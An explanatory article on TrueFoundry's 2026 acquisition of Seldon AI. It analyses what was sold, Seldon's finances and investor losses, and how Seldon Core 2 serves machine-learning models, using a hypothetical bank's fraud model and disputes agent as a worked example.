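# TrueFoundry's acquisition of Seldon AI

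## The acquisition and the technology behind it

TrueFoundry, a San Francisco company whose software deploys and governs AI models and agents, announced on 24 June 2026 that it had acquired Seldon AI, a British maker of software for running machine-learning models. It did not disclose the price, as SiliconANGLE's *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026) noted. Seldon's customers, many of them banks, retailers and healthcare companies, already run predictive models, which return a score, a class or a forecast. These models run on Kubernetes, open-source software that runs and scales programs across a group of computers called a cluster. TrueFoundry said in its press release that the deal was meant to give a "low-disruption path" from predictive models to agents on the same clusters. An agent is software in which a large language model (LLM),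 a model that generates text and takes instructions in ordinary language, chooses and carries out a series of steps.

The date is that of TrueFoundry's (2026) press release on Business Wire. *TrueFoundry + Seldon*, a blog post by TrueFoundry's chief executive, Nikunj Bajaj (2026), could suggest a later date, because it opens with "Today we're sharing" but was published on 23 July, a month after the release. The post calls the purchase the company's second major step of the year. The first was the Agent Gateway, a product for supervising agents, which Jain (2026) presented in *Introducing Agent Gateway* on 28 May, just under four weeks before the deal. TrueFoundry therefore already had an agent product when it acquired Seldon's customers, who are an obvious group to offer it to.

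### The two companies

Alex Housley founded Seldon in 2014. He had been building a startup that served billions of personalised news recommendations and had struggled to get models to work at that scale, according to *Alex Housley*, a profile from OpenUK, a British open-technology body. Seldon was incorporated on 28 August 2014, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for SELDON TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (09188032)*, though Seldon's *Our Mission* traces the company's roots to 2011. Housley was chief executive until 2023 and then took charge of product and technology. Seldon sells large companies software that keeps trained models running and answering requests, and tools for monitoring their performance. It lists banking, retail, telecommunications, insurance and gaming as its markets. Bajaj names Best Buy, Verizon and PayPal among its customers, and SiliconANGLE adds Johnson & Johnson,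 Audi and Experian. A speaker page at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, credits Seldon's platform with more than 10 million installations. That figure is probably a poor guide to the number of firms involved, since automated systems can install the same open-source package repeatedly.

TrueFoundry is younger than Seldon and has changed more. Bajaj, Abhishek Choudhary and Anuraag Gutgutia founded it in 2021. Bajaj and Choudhary came from Meta, and Gutgutia was an angel investor, according to siliconindia's *TrueFoundry raises $2.3 million seed fund led by Sequoia India and Surge*. Their original product helped startups and small businesses deploy and monitor machine-learning models, so TrueFoundry began in Seldon's line of work but with smaller customers. By the time Intel Capital, one of its backers, published *Our Investment in TrueFoundry*,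 the company was selling large enterprises a platform for generative AI applications. TrueFoundry (2025) named Siemens Healthineers, ResMed, Automation Anywhere and NVIDIA as customers or partners, and Bajaj's list from July 2026 also includes Mastercard, Cargill and Pfizer.

TrueFoundry now sells a deployment platform, AI Deploy, which runs models and other programs on a customer's clusters, and an AI gateway. The gateway is a service that sits between applications and the models or tools they use, and routes, limits, checks and records each call. The company says the gateway handles more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day and the deployment platform manages more than 1,000 clusters. The token figure presumably reflects recent growth in the use of LLMs. The cluster figure is harder to interpret, because TrueFoundry had already reported "1,000+ clusters" in February 2025,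 sixteen months before the deal. By August 2026, TrueFoundry was describing itself in press releases as an AI gateway provider.

### What the executives said

In the press release, Bajaj argued that companies run predictive models and agents side by side but manage them as "two separate infrastructure problems". He said Seldon built the foundation for the models and TrueFoundry brings the means of controlling agents, giving customers one place to run and oversee everything. Mark Stripp, Seldon's vice-president for go-to-market (roughly, sales and marketing), called the acquisition "a leapfrog opportunity" for customers. He stressed that the combined platform would use the Kubernetes infrastructure those customers had spent years on.

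Both men were addressing customers who had just learned that their supplier had a new owner, and part of their job was to reassure them. But a company can keep its Kubernetes clusters and still have to change the software that serves models on them. In his July post, Bajaj promised Seldon's customers that "your ML keeps running on our AI Deploy platform", and AI Deploy is TrueFoundry's product. He also said TrueFoundry was buying Seldon's "business and customers", which is a narrower description than the release's headline.

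### A fraud model in production

A hypothetical bank that checks card payments for fraud can illustrate what each company's software does. When somebody taps a card, the bank's payment system has a fraction of a second to decide whether to approve the payment. It sends a predictive model the amount, the merchant, the country and the time since the card's last use. The model returns a probability of fraud, say 0.93. The bank then applies its own rule, which might be to decline any payment above 0.9, ask the customer to confirm any between 0.6 and 0.9, and approve the rest.

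The bank trained this model earlier on past payments that it knew to be legitimate or fraudulent, and it repeats the training every few weeks or months. Running the trained model on a new payment is called *inference*, and this happens every time a customer pays for something.

A trained model is stored as a file. *Model serving* means running a program that loads the file into memory, receives requests, passes the data to the model and returns its answers, for as many payments as arrive at once. The bank packages this program with everything it needs and tells Kubernetes to keep, for example, ten copies running. If a machine fails, Kubernetes starts the lost copies on another one. The bank can also set it to add copies on the last Saturday before Christmas and remove them in January. But Kubernetes manages programs of every kind, and on its own it offers no way to compare two versions of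 a fraud model or detect that the scores have become outdated.

Fraudsters change their habits and honest customers start shopping somewhere new, so live payments gradually look less like those in the training data. This change is called *drift*, and it can make a model less accurate without producing any error message. The bank therefore retrains the model. Switching every payment to the new version at once would be reckless, so the usual precaution is a *canary rollout*, in which the new version gets perhaps 5% of live payments while staff watch the results, and takes over the rest only if the results stay good. Seldon's *Concepts* documentation also describes a more cautious test, in which the new model receives a copy of some live traffic and its answers never reach the user. The bank could run this test for a week to see which payments the new version would have blocked. The tools and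 practices for deploying, monitoring and updating models are called *MLOps*, short for "machine learning operations".

Both companies' products separate the *control plane* from the *data plane*. The control plane determines what runs where and under which rules, so it receives an engineer's instruction to "send 5% of payments to version 8". The payments themselves travel through the data plane. In Seldon's *Architecture*, the control plane loads models, updates versions and sets up experiments, while the data plane carries requests to the models and returns their answers. Seldon designed the two so that inference can continue when the control plane is down. If that happened at the bank, engineers might be unable to release a new version for an hour, but cards would still work in shops.

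### An agent for disputed payments

Suppose the bank wants to automate some of its work on disputes, and a customer writes, "I don't recognise this £84 payment from Tuesday." The fraud model can't process this message because it takes in a fixed set of facts and returns a number. An LLM can read the message, but by itself it can only produce text and can't look up the customer's account.

The bank therefore gives it *tools*, which are functions that the LLM can call by name. One looks up a transaction, another fetches the merchant's details, and a third opens a refund. The LLM reads the complaint and writes a structured request to use the transaction tool for this customer and for Tuesday. The agent program around the LLM carries out the request and adds the result to the LLM's input. The LLM then picks the next step. It might request the score that the fraud model gave the payment at the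 time. It might find that the merchant trades under one name and bills under another (a common source of such complaints), and draft a reply explaining this. Or it might determine that the complaint is valid and call the refund tool. The loop continues until the LLM produces a final answer or the program stops it.

Running an LLM agent that handles disputes differs from running a fraud model in both cost and risk. The bank calls the fraud model once per payment, at a cost it can predict. The agent might make three LLM calls or thirty for a single dispute, often to a model that another company hosts and charges for by the token. If the agent has a refund tool, a bad decision can also move money directly, whereas a bad fraud score passes through the bank's own rule before anything happens.

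The gateway is a single service that every call from the agent to an LLM or a tool must pass through, so the bank can set its rules there. For example, the bank can let the disputes agent read transactions but not issue refunds, or limit how much it spends on LLM calls in a day. The gateway can also send a request to a second LLM provider if the first is down, and it keeps a record for the auditors. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, so the gateway can check one format where it might otherwise have dozens. Many others offer similar services. The Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced a free, open-source gateway for the same kinds of traffic on 4 June, three weeks before the Seldon deal.

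TrueFoundry uses "control plane" in more than one sense. It calls its AI Gateway a "unified control plane", and Bajaj uses "Control Plane for Enterprise AI" for the whole company. In the engineering sense, a gateway has both a control plane and a data plane. Envoy AI Gateway's *Architecture*, which documents another open-source product, describes a control plane that handles configuration and a separate proxy that serves as the data plane. TrueFoundry's technical documentation makes a similar distinction, with the control plane as the orchestration layer and the gateway among the parts that do the executing. In the bank example, the rule against refunds is in the control plane, and the agent's refund request arrives in the data plane, where the gateway rejects it. When TrueFoundry promises "one control plane" in its announcements, it means something closer to a single product for managing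 everything.

### Which product covers which part

In a technical post first published on the day of the announcement, TrueFoundry (2026) says the two companies solved neighbouring parts of the same problem. Seldon specialised in serving predictive models, while TrueFoundry took a broader approach. The products map onto the bank's system as follows.

| Part of the bank's system | Seldon | TrueFoundry |
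|---|---|---|
| Serving the fraud model | Core 2, with its MLServer program | AI Deploy |
| Releasing a new version | Core 2 | AI Deploy |
| Watching for drift | Alibi Detect | A capability TrueFoundry expects to gain from Seldon |
| Running the disputes agent | LLMs as components of Core 2 pipelines | AI Deploy |
| Checking and recording the agent's calls | None named in the announcements | AI Gateway, including the MCP and Agent Gateways |
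| The cluster itself | The bank's own | The bank's own |

The products in the first two rows overlap more than "neighbouring" suggests, since both companies have a product for the same job. TrueFoundry describes AI Deploy as a layer for running models, training jobs and LLMs on the customer's own Kubernetes clusters, so it could easily run a fraud model. The division in the fourth row isn't clear either. Seldon started out with tools for machine learning and, as SiliconANGLE reports, later added inference for agents. Its documentation now lists LLMs among the models that Core 2 can work with, whether the customer hosts them or calls them through an outside provider. The gateway row is the only one where TrueFoundry brings something for which neither company points to a Seldon equivalent.

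The gateway does not depend on the rest, though. TrueFoundry says in its deployment documentation that customers who only need governed access to LLMs from outside providers can use the gateway alone, without attaching any clusters. If so, the bank could buy the gateway for its disputes agent and leave the fraud model where it is, on Seldon's software or anyone else's.

The case for joining the two depends on requests that use both. TrueFoundry's example is a single request that passes through a fraud model, an LLM and an agent with a tool, with the same logging and rules at every step. Something similar happens at the bank when the disputes agent looks up the score the payment got on Tuesday. If the bank has registered the fraud model on the gateway, an option TrueFoundry offers for models on AI Deploy, the score and refund requests go into one record, which an auditor can read in order.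 Card payments at the till, however, need only a score. Sending them through the gateway would add 3 to 4 milliseconds, by TrueFoundry's figure, and another component that has to be working whenever a customer taps a card.

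## What was sold and what the accounts show

In its press release, TrueFoundry announced "the acquisition of Seldon AI", which is a brand name. The next day SiliconANGLE reported that TrueFoundry had acquired the registered company, Seldon Technologies Ltd. A month later TrueFoundry's chief executive, Bajaj, wrote that it had acquired "Seldon's business and customers". Taken literally, SiliconANGLE and Bajaj describe different transactions, with different consequences for Seldon's customers, staff, creditors and investors. All three statements could, however, be loose descriptions of one transaction.

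### Shares or business

In a share purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders and becomes the owner of the company itself. Seldon Technologies would remain the party to every contract it had signed, so a bank that used its software would keep the same supplier, unless its contract let it leave after a change of ownership. Staff would keep the same employer. The company would still owe its existing debts, which is why buyers of shares look so hard for hidden ones. Seldon had 57 shareholders in October 2025, according to Endole's *Seldon Technologies Limited*, a summary of the company's public filings. TrueFoundry would have needed all of them to sell, or a clause in Seldon's articles that let a majority force the rest to sell.

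In a business purchase, the company itself sells assets such as its software, brand and customer contracts, and its shareholders keep the company. Under English law, a supplier can't transfer its obligations without the customer's agreement, so the bank would normally have to consent to its new supplier. Staff who work in the business move automatically to the buyer on their existing terms, under the Transfer of Undertakings regulations (TUPE). Most debts stay with the company unless the buyer agrees to take them on. The buyer pays the company, which has to pay its creditors before its shareholders can receive any of the money.

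SiliconANGLE's wording is probably weak evidence for a share purchase. It puts a legal suffix on nearly every company in its article, from TrueFoundry Inc. to Audi AG, so "Seldon Technologies Ltd." may just be house style. Bajaj's wording deserves more weight because he runs the buyer, and he used the phrase in his opening sentence and referred to "Acquiring Seldon's business" again near the end. He also wrote of Seldon's customers "as they become TrueFoundry customers", which would be natural if each contract still had to move. But executives often say "business" when they mean "company", and TrueFoundry might want to move customers onto its own contracts either way. A business purchase seems somewhat more likely.

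Seldon's 2026 confirmation statement should show whether TrueFoundry bought the company's shares or only its business. Every British company files this statement with Companies House each year, reporting any changes among its shareholders. Endole lists Seldon's as due on 11 September 2026. If TrueFoundry bought the shares before the statement's date of 28 August, the statement should list TrueFoundry or one of its subsidiaries as the new owner. If it bought only the business, the old shareholders should still be listed, though the company may have a new name, since a buyer usually wants the brand.

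An insolvency would appear in the Companies House record as the appointment of an administrator or liquidator, with a notice in The Gazette, Britain's official public record. Bajaj's phrase does not establish that Seldon was insolvent, because solvent companies, as well as administrators, can sell a business without selling the company itself. Neither TrueFoundry's release nor Bajaj's post mentions an insolvency, and without a filing there is no good reason to infer one.

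Neither text gives the number of Seldon employees who joined TrueFoundry. Bajaj wrote that "deep, vertical-specific expertise" was coming over from Seldon, but he was referring to the customers.

### A small company with large customers

Seldon's last accounts before the sale cover the year to 31 March 2025. They are group accounts, which combine the company with its subsidiaries. The 2025 figures below come from Endole, and the 2024 figures are calculated from the changes it reports.

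| | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | £1.6m | £1.87m | +16% |
| Cash at year-end | £5.0m | £1.58m | −69% |
| Employees | 54 | 31 | −43% |
| Total assets | £7.1m | £3.26m | −54% |
| Total liabilities | £0.84m | £0.61m | −27% |
| Net assets | £6.3m | £2.65m | −58% |

Turnover grew while the workforce shrank by almost half, so sales per employee roughly doubled, from £30,000 to £60,000. That is still far too little to pay for a software engineer in London. Net assets fell by £3.62 million over the year, even though Seldon raised them by issuing shares twice. Its loss was therefore probably at least £3.62 million, or about £2 for every £1 of sales.

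Its cash fell by £3.44 million, or about £287,000 a month. At that rate, the £1.58 million left in March 2025 would have lasted until September. That estimate is too pessimistic, because the company had cut staff during the year and was presumably spending less by the end of it. British accounts give the average number of employees over the year, so Seldon may well have had fewer than 31 in March. But even at half the rate, the money would have run out in early 2026 unless Seldon sold much more or found new funding.

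Seldon did raise some money. Endole lists four share issues in less than nine months, on 16 December 2024, 18 February 2025, 8 April 2025 and 4 September 2025. A company raising money to grow usually does it in one large round every year or two. Four issues so close together look more like existing investors putting in more cash, although one or more could be staff exercising share options. The first two clearly didn't bring in enough to cover the year's losses.

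Earlier rounds had been larger. Seldon raised about $33 million in all, according to SiliconANGLE, from backers including AlbionVC, Bright Pixel and Cambridge Innovation Capital. Companies House's *Filing history for SELDON TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (09188032)* shows share issues in January 2019, on 27 October 2020, in May 2021 and in March 2023. Two new directors, including the venture capital investor Nadine Torbey, joined the board on 27 October 2020. According to Companies House, the founder, Alex Housley, stopped being a "person with significant control" the same day. That status normally comes with more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes, so he had probably given up his blocking stake more than five years before the sale.

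Seldon's turnover in the year to March 2025 works out at about £310,000 for each of the six large companies that Bajaj and SiliconANGLE name, if all six were paying and Seldon had no other customers. It did have others, so the true average is lower. Some of the six may also have stopped being customers by then, or have used mainly the software that Seldon gives away. Even £310,000 a year is a minor contract for companies of this size, so TrueFoundry was buying an introduction to them more than a large income from them.

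### How Albion's stake went to nothing

AlbionVC manages several venture capital trusts, which are companies listed on the London Stock Exchange that invest in small British firms and offer their own shareholders tax relief. The trusts' reports value each holding, so they are a rare public source on how Seldon's investors fared.

Albion Enterprise VCT's *Half-yearly Financial Report (unaudited) for the six months to 30 September 2025* (2025) values its Seldon shares, which carried 6.0% of the votes, at £434,000. The trust paid £1.461 million for them, so it had already written off 70% of the cost, including £195,000 in the previous six months.

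Albion Enterprise VCT's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) lists Seldon among "realisations or write-offs", with nil proceeds and a loss of £1.496 million on cost. That cost is £35,000 higher than it was in September. The opening value is also £35,000 higher, at £664,000 compared with the £629,000 implied by September's figures (a value of £434,000 after a fall of £195,000). The trust adjusts its opening values for money added during the year, so it almost certainly put another £35,000 into Seldon after September and lost that as well.

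Albion's investors may have lost more than the £1.496 million. Albion Enterprise merged with another trust, Albion Development, in December 2024, and it counts any shares that came with the merger at their value on that day. If Albion Development had bought Seldon shares at a higher price, the figure leaves out the loss from before the merger.

Albion's entry for Seldon also seems to mean more than a low valuation. The trust valued its stake in Toqio, a financial technology company, at nil in March 2026, but kept Toqio, with 4.0% of the votes, in its table of current investments, which no longer included Seldon. The heading would apply whether Albion Enterprise VCT sold its Seldon shares for nothing, gave them up in some reorganisation, or concluded that they would never be worth anything again.

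Ben Larkin, the trust's chairman, wrote that the trust had written off some investments that had failed to meet their business plans. He didn't name them, but Seldon is probably one, because it was among only five companies on the list that brought in no money. Larkin added that the trust had already largely written these investments down in earlier years. That describes the other four better than Seldon, which made up £664,000 of the five companies' £773,000 value at the start of the year. Seldon's final fall in value was therefore fairly sudden.

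Albion Enterprise's directors signed their report on 14 July 2026, three weeks after TrueFoundry's announcement, so that report alone can't show whether the loss came before the sale. A sister trust, Albion Technology & General VCT, ended its financial year on 31 December 2025, and its chairman signed its report on 28 April 2026, eight weeks before the announcement. That report also lists Seldon with nil proceeds, on a cost of £1.318 million and an opening value of £852,000. If both trusts treated the company alike, as one would expect under a single manager, the last of the value was lost between October and December 2025. Albion regarded the money as gone by the end of April 2026 at the latest.

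This still leaves the cause open. Seldon may have run short of cash in the autumn and its investors may have declined to put in more, with TrueFoundry becoming involved only afterwards. In that case, the investors who had financed the company may not have been the ones who sold it to TrueFoundry. Alternatively, the sale may have happened earlier than it seems. Neither TrueFoundry's release nor Bajaj's post gives a completion date, and companies sometimes announce a deal months after they agree it. Albion might have recorded a nil return in December because it already knew the terms. The £35,000 would fit either explanation, as a small sum to keep Seldon running while it looked for a buyer or finished negotiating with one.

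### Why £7.2 million is not Seldon's value

Albion Enterprise's last valuation is not a reliable guide to the value of the whole company. Its stake was valued at £434,000 and carried 6.0% of the votes, which would put the company at about £7.2 million (£434,000 ÷ 0.06) if every share had the same value and the same vote. That is rarely true of a company with venture capital investors.

Such investors usually buy preference shares. If the company is sold for a low price, holders of these shares get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Seldon's terms may have differed, but its share classes very likely carried unequal rights. It renamed a share class in September 2020 and again in February 2021, when Companies House records show it also varied the rights attached to its shares.

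Dividing a fund's proceeds by its share of the votes can greatly overstate the sale price. In a made-up example, investors have put £20 million into a company for preference shares that carry 60% of the votes. One fund supplied £2 million of that, so it has a tenth of the preference shares and 6% of the votes. The company is sold for £4.34 million. The preference shareholders have first claim on £20 million, so they receive the whole price, and the fund gets a tenth of it, £434,000. Dividing £434,000 by 6% gives £7.2 million, which is two-thirds too high.

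The same division can also give an answer that is too low. Suppose the company later raised another £5 million from new investors who must be paid first, and the fund still has 6% of the votes. In a sale, the new investors would take the first £5 million and the fund would get a tenth of the rest. The company would have to sell for £9.34 million for the fund's share to reach £434,000.

So TrueFoundry may have paid more or less than £7.2 million. The figure is based on the fund manager's own estimate, in a report that no auditor had reviewed. Three months later, Albion's other trust had probably reduced its stake to nothing.

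### What TrueFoundry could have paid

TrueFoundry's known funding was about $21 million, less than Seldon's $33 million. It announced a $19 million Series A round in February 2025, and siliconindia reported a $2.3 million seed round. By June 2026 it had also had sixteen months to spend the $19 million. It had income from customers and may have raised money that it never announced, but it probably couldn't have paid tens of millions of dollars in cash. It could have paid in its own shares, or agreed to pay more later if enough of Seldon's customers stayed, and neither would have required much cash at the time.

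Seldon's accounts also make a high price implausible. For Seldon's backers to recover their $33 million, TrueFoundry would have had to pay roughly £25 million, or 13 times turnover, for a company with heavy losses and little cash. At £7.2 million, it would have paid almost four times turnover. That is plausible for software with loyal customers, but high for a company that urgently needed money and may not have had another bidder.

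Albion's nil return might limit the possible sale price, depending on when its trusts gave up their shares. If they still held them at the sale and got nothing, the price can't have been more than Seldon's debts and costs plus the claims of any shareholders who ranked ahead of Albion. Endole puts the debts at only £609,000 in March 2025. In that case, for the price to have reached several million pounds, Seldon would have needed to borrow heavily over the following year or issue many shares that ranked above Albion's. The four share issues between December 2024 and September 2025 could have ranked above Albion's, because investors who rescue a struggling company often demand to be paid first. If the trusts had already given up their shares before the sale, their nil return doesn't limit the price.

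The price was therefore probably low and almost certainly a small fraction of what investors had put into Seldon. It could have been under £1 million or several times that, and the published figures don't allow a closer estimate.

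## How Seldon's software serves models

Seldon's main product is Seldon Core, which a customer installs on its own Kubernetes cluster. The current version is Core 2, though some companies still run its predecessor, Core 1. Either could serve the bank's fraud model, but they divide the work differently, which affects what the bank has to maintain and what happens when something breaks.

### One request through Core 2

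When somebody taps a card, the bank's payment system sends Core 2 a request in the Open Inference Protocol (also called the V2 protocol), a shared format for model servers. The request contains the model's name and its inputs as *tensors*, arrays of numbers with a name, a shape and a data type. If the fraud model takes four numbers, the request contains one tensor of shape [1, 4], meaning one payment with four values. According to Seldon, the protocol also covers calls for checking a server's health and looking up a model's details. Any server that follows the protocol can answer the same request, so the bank could later switch server programs without rewriting its payment system.

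In the architecture that Seldon documents, the request takes this route:

1. Envoy, an open-source proxy, receives the request. All traffic enters through Envoy, which forwards each request to one of the server copies that hold the fraud model, with a preference for copies that have less work in progress.
2. A helper program beside the model server takes the request, records statistics about it and passes it on. Seldon calls this helper the Agent, but it has nothing to do with LLM agents, so "server agent" is a safer name.
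3. The model server runs the fraud model and gets a score of, say, 0.93. The server is either MLServer, Seldon's own program for many kinds of model, or Triton, an Nvidia program built for fast deep learning.
4. The score goes back through the server agent and Envoy to the payment system, which applies the bank's rule and declines the payment.

The scheduler, the main part of the control plane, did its work earlier, so it isn't on this route. When an engineer registered the fraud model, a program called the controller picked up the instruction from Kubernetes and sent it to the scheduler. Seldon's *Scheduling* explains that the scheduler then filters and sorts the available servers to find the best one for the model. The server must have enough free memory and the right software. KubeDojo's *Module 9.9*, an independent tutorial, gives the example of a model that requires XGBoost, a library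 for decision-tree models. If no server offers XGBoost, the model never becomes ready. Once the scheduler finds a suitable server, the server agent fetches the model's file and loads it, and the scheduler sends Envoy the new route.

### When the control plane fails

Core 2 can run only one copy of the scheduler, because the scheduler keeps its records on its own disk. If that copy crashes, card payments continue because Envoy still has its routes and the model servers still have their models. But the bank's engineers can't change anything until the scheduler is running again.

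After a restart, the scheduler waits for the expected model servers to reconnect, for up to 10 minutes by default, before carrying out new instructions. This protects live traffic from changes made before the scheduler has confirmed what is running. But if the bank has just released a faulty fraud model, its engineers may be unable to withdraw it through Core 2 during that time. They would need another way to stop using the model's scores, such as a switch in the payment system.

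The protection probably also weakens if a machine fails during the outage. Seldon says Envoy copies get their routing information from the scheduler. A copy that Kubernetes starts while the scheduler is down would therefore presumably have no routes. A restarted model server might also come back without its models. The bank can reduce this risk by running several copies of Envoy and the model servers on different machines. Seldon also says the single scheduler has not been a bottleneck in its performance tests, but gives no figures.

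### From Core 1 to Core 2

In Core 1, a single Kubernetes resource called a SeldonDeployment defines the models, the containers they run in and the order in which they handle a request. A container is a program packaged with everything it needs. *Adaptive Configuration Selection for Multi-Model Inference Pipelines in Edge Computing* (2025) describes a typical set-up, in which engineers package each model as a container image and use the SeldonDeployment file to set its computing resources, number of copies and network ports.

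Core 2 splits this one description into separate resources, of which four matter most to the bank:

| Resource | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Model | Where the fraud model's file is, which software it needs and how much memory it takes |
| Server | A group of MLServer or Triton copies, with their processors and memory |
| Pipeline | The steps a request passes through and the data each step receives |
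| Experiment | How to divide traffic between versions |

The bank's data scientists can therefore point a Model at a newly trained file without changing the servers, and the operations team can add memory to a Server without changing the models. *Desiderata for next generation of ML model serving* (Akoush, Paleyes and colleagues, 2022) argues for this separation because different teams usually own the two parts. All four authors were affiliated with Seldon, and the paper sets out design aims rather than testing them. Still, the argument makes sense for a large bank, where the people who train models rarely run the clusters.

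Core 2 also changed how models work together. In Core 1, a central program, the orchestrator, calls each model in turn and passes the results along. Seldon's own *Dataflow with Kafka* says that the orchestrator is a bottleneck, that every request fails if it fails, and that it makes data hard to trace between steps.

The orchestrator was fairly quick, though. Seldon's *Benchmarking* reports that it added 9 milliseconds to a request over REST and 4 over gRPC, two common ways for programs to exchange requests. The test used an image classifier on a three-machine cluster with 24 virtual processors and 96 GB of memory. The page is undated and lists a check of statistical confidence as future work, so the figures are only a rough guide. A bank with a fraction of a second to approve a payment would rarely have changed systems to save 9 milliseconds. Shared servers and access to the data between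 steps are better reasons to use Core 2.

### Pipelines and Kafka

The bank might want to convert a payment into pounds, then run the fraud model, and send a copy of the data to a drift detector. In Core 2 these steps form a pipeline, and the data moves between them through Apache Kafka, open-source software that stores messages in named streams called topics. Each step has one topic for its input and another for its output.

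Three programs handle the request. The *pipeline gateway* receives it from Envoy, writes it to the pipeline's input topic and waits for a result. The *dataflow engine* moves data from one step to the next, and renames tensors when one model's output name differs from the next model's input name. The *model gateway* reads each step's input from Kafka, sends it to the right model server and writes the result back to Kafka. When the final result appears, the pipeline gateway returns it to the payment system. With two models, this takes about six writes to Kafka, whereas Core 1's orchestrator would make two direct calls.

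In exchange, the bank can see the input and output of every step. If a customer complains about a declined payment, an investigator can check whether the currency conversion or the fraud model went wrong, provided the bank has kept the data. Engineers can also add a new step, such as a second drift detector, without disturbing the existing ones.

Seldon's *Pipelines* describes several ways to combine steps. An *inner join* waits until all of a step's inputs have arrived. An *outer join* waits for a fixed time and then proceeds with whatever has arrived, so a 50-millisecond window adds at least 50 milliseconds to that step. A *trigger* starts a step when a particular output appears, without passing that output on. The bank could use one to run a slower, more accurate model only on payments that the first model found hard to judge. Core 2 also allows loops, but Seldon's *Pipeline Config* warns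 that a badly configured one can combine messages from different rounds, and this would be a serious fault in an agent's loop.

Kafka also makes pipelines more resilient. If a model server goes down, requests wait in Kafka and are processed when the server returns. This helps less with card payments, because the shop's card terminal will have timed out by then, than with work where no one is waiting, such as rescoring yesterday's payments overnight. Seldon says the design has no single point of failure. That is fair for the individual steps, but every pipeline depends on the Kafka cluster, so if Kafka stopped, all the bank's pipelines would stop too. Ordinary requests to a single model would continue because they don't pass through Kafka.

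How much time Kafka adds is unclear. Seldon's *Testing Pipelines* divides the delay into the time taken by the models on the slowest path and an overhead at each step for copying data and writing it to Kafka, but gives no figures for either. *Model Performance Metrics* supplies scripts for load-testing Core 2 but no results. A well-run Kafka cluster nearby can usually deliver a message in a few milliseconds, so six writes might add 10 to 30 milliseconds. That is a guess, and a bank should measure the actual delay. Seldon's scripts can send requests both directly to a model server and through a one-step pipeline, and the difference in response time would be the overhead.

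The maximum traffic is easier to predict, because a simple chain cannot run faster than its slowest model. If the conversion step can handle 1,000 requests a second and the fraud model only 400, the pipeline can handle 400, and adding copies of the conversion step would not raise that limit.

Seldon's *Kafka Integration* says Kafka is separate from the main Seldon software and is the customer's responsibility, and it strongly recommends paying for a managed Kafka service in production. Seldon's *Core 2 Configuration* says the network connection to Kafka affects pipeline speed, particularly when Kafka runs in a different cluster. The bank also has to protect the payment details that accumulate in Kafka and decide when to delete them.

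A bank using the software must also choose the number of *partitions*, the parts into which Kafka divides each topic so that several programs can read it at once. According to Seldon's *Scalability of Pipelines*, the number of dataflow-engine copies in use can't exceed the number of pipelines multiplied by the number of partitions. With one pipeline and four partitions, a bank that asks for nine copies gets four. Spreading a pipeline over more copies than there are partitions can lose requests, and changing the setting on a live system may cause downtime, depending on how Kafka reassigns the work. However, Seldon's page on scaling its services describes the limit per pipeline as fixed at one, so the bank would have to check which rule applies to its installed version.

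Pipelines are worth these drawbacks when several models handle each request and someone needs to trace the results. The bank can leave them out for a single fraud model that returns one score.

### Many models on one server

A large bank might have a hundred fraud models, for different countries, card types and kinds of merchant. The usual way to serve them on Kubernetes is to give each model its own container. Akoush and colleagues calculate how many machines and how much memory this would take for 20,000 models. Kubernetes runs containers in groups of one or more, called pods, and supports at most 110 pods per machine, so the models would need about 200 machines. The smallest machine on Google Cloud has 1 GB of memory, so the total would be at least 200 GB.

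They expect that figure to fall to about a tenth if models share servers. This is an estimate rather than a measurement, and it applies to the overhead of running so many separate servers. Sharing doesn't reduce the memory the models themselves need, so the saving is large for thousands of tiny models and minor for a few big ones.

Core 2 can also register more models on a server than fit in its memory, which Seldon calls *overcommit*. According to Seldon's *Multi-Model Serving*, the server agent tracks when each model last received a request. When it needs room, it removes the least recently used model from memory but keeps a copy of its file on the server's disk. If a request then arrives for that model, the agent reloads it, which takes at least about 100 milliseconds, before passing the request on.

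Suppose each of the bank's 100 models takes 500 MB. Together they need 50 GB, and a server with 16 GB of memory for models can hold 32 of them at once. The other 68 would have to stay on disk. By default, however, Core 2 limits overcommit to 10%, which allows 17.6 GB of registered models, or 35 models. To register all 100, the bank would have to raise the limit to about 213%.

Whether it should do so depends on the traffic. If 30 of the models receive nearly all the requests, those 30 will stay in memory and few customers will notice a delay. If requests are spread evenly over all 100, about 68% of them will arrive for a model that isn't loaded. Even at 20 requests a second, that means roughly 14 reloads a second. If the server reloads models one at a time and each takes 100 milliseconds, every second of traffic will require 1.4 seconds of loading, and the queue will keep growing.

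The default limit of 10% is a reasonable compromise here. Without overcommit, the bank would need four such servers for its 100 models. With the default, it needs three, which can register 105 models and hold 96 in memory. Four of the bank's models are then on disk at any time, usually those for rare kinds of payment, so customers who make such payments may have to wait longer.

All of this relies on the memory figures that the bank's staff enter for each model and server, because Core 2 doesn't yet manage memory automatically. If a data scientist enters 200 MB for a model that takes 500 MB, the scheduler may put too many models on one server, which could then run out of memory.

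### Adaptive batching

MLServer can run one model on many requests at once, which Seldon calls *adaptive batching*. It holds the first request for a moment while others arrive, then passes them to the model together. This saves time because every call to a model has some fixed overhead, such as moving data to a GPU, and because many models can process twenty rows of data almost as fast as one.

Suppose the fraud model receives 1,000 requests a second and each call takes 10 milliseconds. Without batching, the calls add up to 10 seconds of work every second, which keeps ten workers (processes that run the model) fully busy. If MLServer waits 20 milliseconds for each batch, about 20 requests share a call, so it makes 50 calls a second instead of 1,000. At 10 milliseconds each, those calls keep one worker busy about half the time.

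The bank has to turn batching on, because MLServer leaves it off by default. Seldon's *Adaptive Batching* describes two settings. The maximum batch size would have to be at least 20 requests here, and the maximum wait would be 0.02 seconds. If the bank set the maximum batch size to 10, each batch would fill in 0.01 seconds. MLServer would then make 100 calls a second, and its single worker would be busy all the time, with no spare capacity for a sudden rise in payments.

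The saving adds a delay to each request, about 10 milliseconds on average and 20 at most, so a score that took 10 milliseconds now takes up to 30. Nobody at a till would notice, but the delay might matter for another system with a strict time limit.

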